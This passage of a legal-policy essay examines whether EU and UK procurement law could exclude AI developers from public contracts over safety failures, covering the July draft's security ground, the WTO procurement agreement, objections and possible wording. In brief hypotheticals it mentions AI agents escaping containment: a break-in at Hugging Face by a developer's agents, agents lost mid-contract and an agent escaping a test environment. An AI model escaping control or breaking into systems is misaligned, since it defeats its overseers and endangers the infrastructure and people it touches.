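The July draft adds a discretionary ground for excluding suppliers that are not reliable enough to rule out risks to the "security and public safety interests" of the EU or a member state. An authority could rely on protected sources, such as an intelligence assessment. The wording resembles the existing ground for defence purchases, but the new ground would apply to ordinary contracts.

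The European Commission's explanation mostly concerns foreign governments and dependence on foreign suppliers, but it also mentions cybersecurity, sensitive information and critical infrastructure. The ground itself does not require a foreign connection, so it could apply to a European or American developer whose systems were dangerous for reasons unrelated to a hostile state. The UK government's guidance on its own national security ground is narrower in this respect.

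An authority buying software for an electricity network could cite the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and argue that a developer unable to contain its own agents was not reliable enough. It would not have to prove that managers had been seriously negligent, because the ground concerns reliability and not fault. OpenAI could answer with evidence of better isolation and monitoring.

The argument weakens as the danger becomes more ordinary. A tax chatbot that gives wrong answers is a nuisance, and possibly expensive, but it hardly threatens a member state's security. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice is a harder case. In everyday English, "public safety" could cover it, but "interests of the Union or of one or several Member States" suggests something larger than harm to individual users. Courts would also expect an authority to act proportionately, since no supplier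 can exclude every risk.

Two other parts of the July draft would give authorities more discretion. One applies at the selection stage, where an authority could assume that a supplier lacked the necessary professional ability if it learned "by any means" that the supplier was a security concern. This clause is not an exclusion ground, so the draft's right to self-clean would not apply. Its absence makes the clause easy to misuse, though a court might well require the authority to hear the supplier anyway.

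Loyens & Loeff confirms that the published proposal also has special rules for ending contracts or excluding suppliers on security grounds while a contract is being performed. The present directive has no equivalent. Under the proposed rules, an authority could end a developer's contract if the developer lost control of its agents partway through and the incident amounted to a security risk.

The proposed second Cybersecurity Act is much more clearly about foreign influence. It would restrict "high-risk suppliers" of digital technology and exclude them from some public procurement, mainly because of their links to countries that the EU considers a cybersecurity concern. The restrictions could apply to a Chinese developer even if its model had passed every safety test, but would not apply to an American developer with careless testing and no such links. The Commission presented the proposal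 to a Council working group on 26 January 2026, and it was still in the legislative process in July.

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is unlikely to include a ground on AI safety, despite its name. When the European Commission announced the plan in 2025, it wanted to expand Europe's data centre capacity and give public bodies a common approach to buying cloud services. In July, the Commission listed it among pending proposals that contain, or are expected to contain, procurement rules. Such rules could well affect which cloud company a ministry may use, but a preference for European computing capacity would not determine how the ministry should treat a developer, European or American, that had lied about its tests.

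### What the WTO agreement allows

Most leading AI developers are American, and the United States, the EU and the UK all belong to the World Trade Organization's Government Procurement Agreement. For contracts the agreement covers, European authorities may not treat American suppliers worse than their own, but they can still exclude an American supplier for its conduct.

Article VIII of the agreement allows exclusion where there is supporting evidence, on grounds such as:

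- bankruptcy
- false declarations
- significant or persistent deficiencies under earlier contracts
- final judgments for serious crimes or other serious offences
- professional misconduct, or conduct that reflects badly on the supplier's commercial integrity
- failure to pay taxes.

The fifth ground is broad enough to cover most safety failures that could matter under EU or UK law. It includes "acts or omissions", so deliberately leaving out a test could count. The words "such as" also mean the list is not exhaustive. An express ground on AI safety would therefore be compatible with Article VIII in principle.

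The main constraints are evidence and equal treatment. A ministry could not exclude an American developer because of a rumour about its testing, and a government could not write a ground that covered American developers but left out a French one that had done the same thing. A neutral rule might still affect American companies most, because they make most of the largest models. It would be easier to defend if it depended on conduct, such as falsifying a test, and if authorities applied it to Mistral in the same way as to OpenAI.

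The agreement lets governments depart from its rules for purchases indispensable to national security. It also allows measures necessary to protect public safety, as long as they are not disguised protectionism. An authority that used the EU's proposed security ground to exclude an American developer might need one of these exceptions if it could not point to any misconduct.

American developers could also lose some of the agreement's benefits for reasons unrelated to safety. According to the press release that Europalov reproduces, the Commission could restrict a country's access to EU contracts to protect the EU's economic security, or if that country denied European companies fair access in return.

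### The case for naming AI safety failures

An express AI ground does not seem to have a prominent advocate yet, so the arguments for it have to be put together from known problems with the existing grounds.

The most obvious argument for naming AI safety in the exclusion grounds is certainty. In its 2025 evaluation of the procurement directives, the European Commission reported that authorities and companies often had difficulty interpreting the grounds. That finding was general, and AI makes the difficulty worse. A procurement officer who reads that a developer skipped a required test must currently argue by analogy with the competition cases. If the law named the deliberate omission of safety tests, the officer would not need that analogy, and developers would know in advance which failures could exclude them from public contracts.

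The second argument is equal treatment. A ministry with good lawyers may exclude a developer for conduct that a small council does not recognise as misconduct. An express ground would give both the same rule to start from, though they could still reach different results. The European Commission makes a similar argument for its single catalogue, warning that scattered grounds lead to unequal treatment of suppliers.

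Finally, naming AI safety as a ground for exclusion could give governments some influence over developers without creating a new regulator. This matters most in the UK, which has no statute written for frontier AI but already has a system for investigating suppliers. If Parliament made false safety assurances a ground for exclusion, developers that wanted government contracts would have another reason to tell the truth about their tests.

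That influence would be limited. A developer with a billion consumer users may not care much about one council's contracts, and somebody still has to establish the facts, as the Zondo commission did before Bain's exclusion.

### Objections and replies

The European Commission wants to remove exclusion grounds that apply to single sectors because they make the law harder to follow. It was not writing about AI, but its reasoning also counts against a separate ground for AI. If legislators add one, others will ask for grounds on medical devices, aviation software and any other technology that causes a scandal. Legislators can instead name AI within an existing ground, much as the present directive names competition law in its preamble.

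Lack of expertise is a more practical problem. Foster and colleagues found that procurement teams already struggle to judge whether an ordinary failure will recur. These teams would find it much harder to judge a developer's test for cyberattack skills. An authority could instead wait for a decision by the AI Office or another regulator, and a ground could require one. This would make the authority's task manageable, but the ground would be of little use against broken voluntary promises, because regulators usually make no decision about them.

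The competition cases largely rebut the objection that a fine and exclusion punish a developer twice, but the objection is much stronger against a mandatory ground. If every authority had to exclude a developer for years after any AI Act fine, however well the developer had reformed, exclusion would in effect be a second penalty. Under a discretionary ground with self-cleaning, an authority could still consider whether it needs protection now.

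The worry that exclusion could lead developers to hide incidents deserves more attention. Regulators depend on developers to report serious incidents because often nobody else knows about them. Suppose a developer's monitoring team discovers that an agent briefly escaped from a test environment. If reporting it might lead to exclusion across Europe, the company's lawyers have a reason to decide the incident was not serious enough to report.

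Legislators could reduce this problem by focusing the ground for exclusion on concealment. A developer that reported an incident promptly and fixed the cause would then face little risk of exclusion. The July draft already moves in this direction by requiring authorities to consider the timing of a supplier's cooperation. Some risk would remain, because an honest report can reveal that managers were grossly negligent, but it would be hard to justify guaranteeing such a company its public contracts just because it reported.

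Also, only a few developers make the most capable models. If a ground applied to two of the leading three, a ministry with a demanding task might have only one bidder and no bargaining power. Authorities might respond by never using the ground, much as departments kept extending Fujitsu's contracts. The shortage of bidders is a good reason to let each authority decide whether to exclude a developer. It only weakly supports having no ground at all, because most public contracts do not need the most capable models.

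The last objection is that contract terms work better than exclusion. A hospital can already write them, they cover the specific product it is buying, and they bind a software firm that uses someone else's model. Such terms will often be the better choice when a developer has been careless but honest.

Contract terms are a poor remedy when a developer lies, and they protect only the authority that wrote them. A hospital's strong contract does not protect a school that signed the developer's standard terms without reading them.

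### How a ground could be worded

These objections affect some versions of an AI ground much more than others. Four possibilities, none of them an official proposal, show the difference:

| Change to the law | What it would achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count the AI Act as "relevant Union legislation" | An authority would need to prove only a breach | It would cover late paperwork as well as dangerous releases |
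| Name skipped or falsified safety tests in the preamble as examples of grave professional misconduct | It would settle that such conduct can count, while keeping the tests of gravity and integrity | An authority would still have to find evidence |
| Create a ground for false public statements about AI safety | It would reach lies told outside a bid | It would miss recklessness that the developer openly admitted |
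| Require exclusion after any AI Act fine | Every authority would act in the same way | It would ignore reform and encourage developers to settle or hide the facts |

The second option looks best for the EU. It would remove the main doubt about whether safety testing counts as part of a developer's professional conduct, without making every missed deadline a reason for exclusion. It would also fit the Commission's wish for fewer separate grounds. The UK could get much of the same benefit by adding AI examples to its guidance on professional misconduct, although guidance cannot settle a dispute about what the Act means.

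Better wording would not help if the developer stayed outside the procurement. The July draft would partly address this by making bidders name their proposed subcontractors and letting an authority demand a replacement for one that had committed grave professional misconduct. That would answer Alderway's argument that authorities may check subcontractors only for breaches of environmental, social and labour law. But if Alderway only licensed a finished model to Brightwell, the council would first have to show that the licence was a subcontract. To close that gap, legislators would have to make bidders name the developer of any model essential to the service, and let authorities check the developer's record whatever the contract between the two companies is called.
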